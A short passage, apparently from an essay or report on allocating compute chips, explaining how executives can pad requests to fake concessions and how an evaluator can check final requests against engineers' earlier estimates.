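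Executives who know that the committee counts concessions can also invent some. A flagship team that wants 4,000 chips could ask for 6,000 and let the officer talk it down to 4,000, much as the conglomerate's managers asked for larger budgets than they used. The drafts would show a concession of 2,000 chips even though the team got all the chips it wanted. The evaluator should therefore compare the final request with the engineers' estimate of what the work needs, preferably one they wrote before the request reached the officer.
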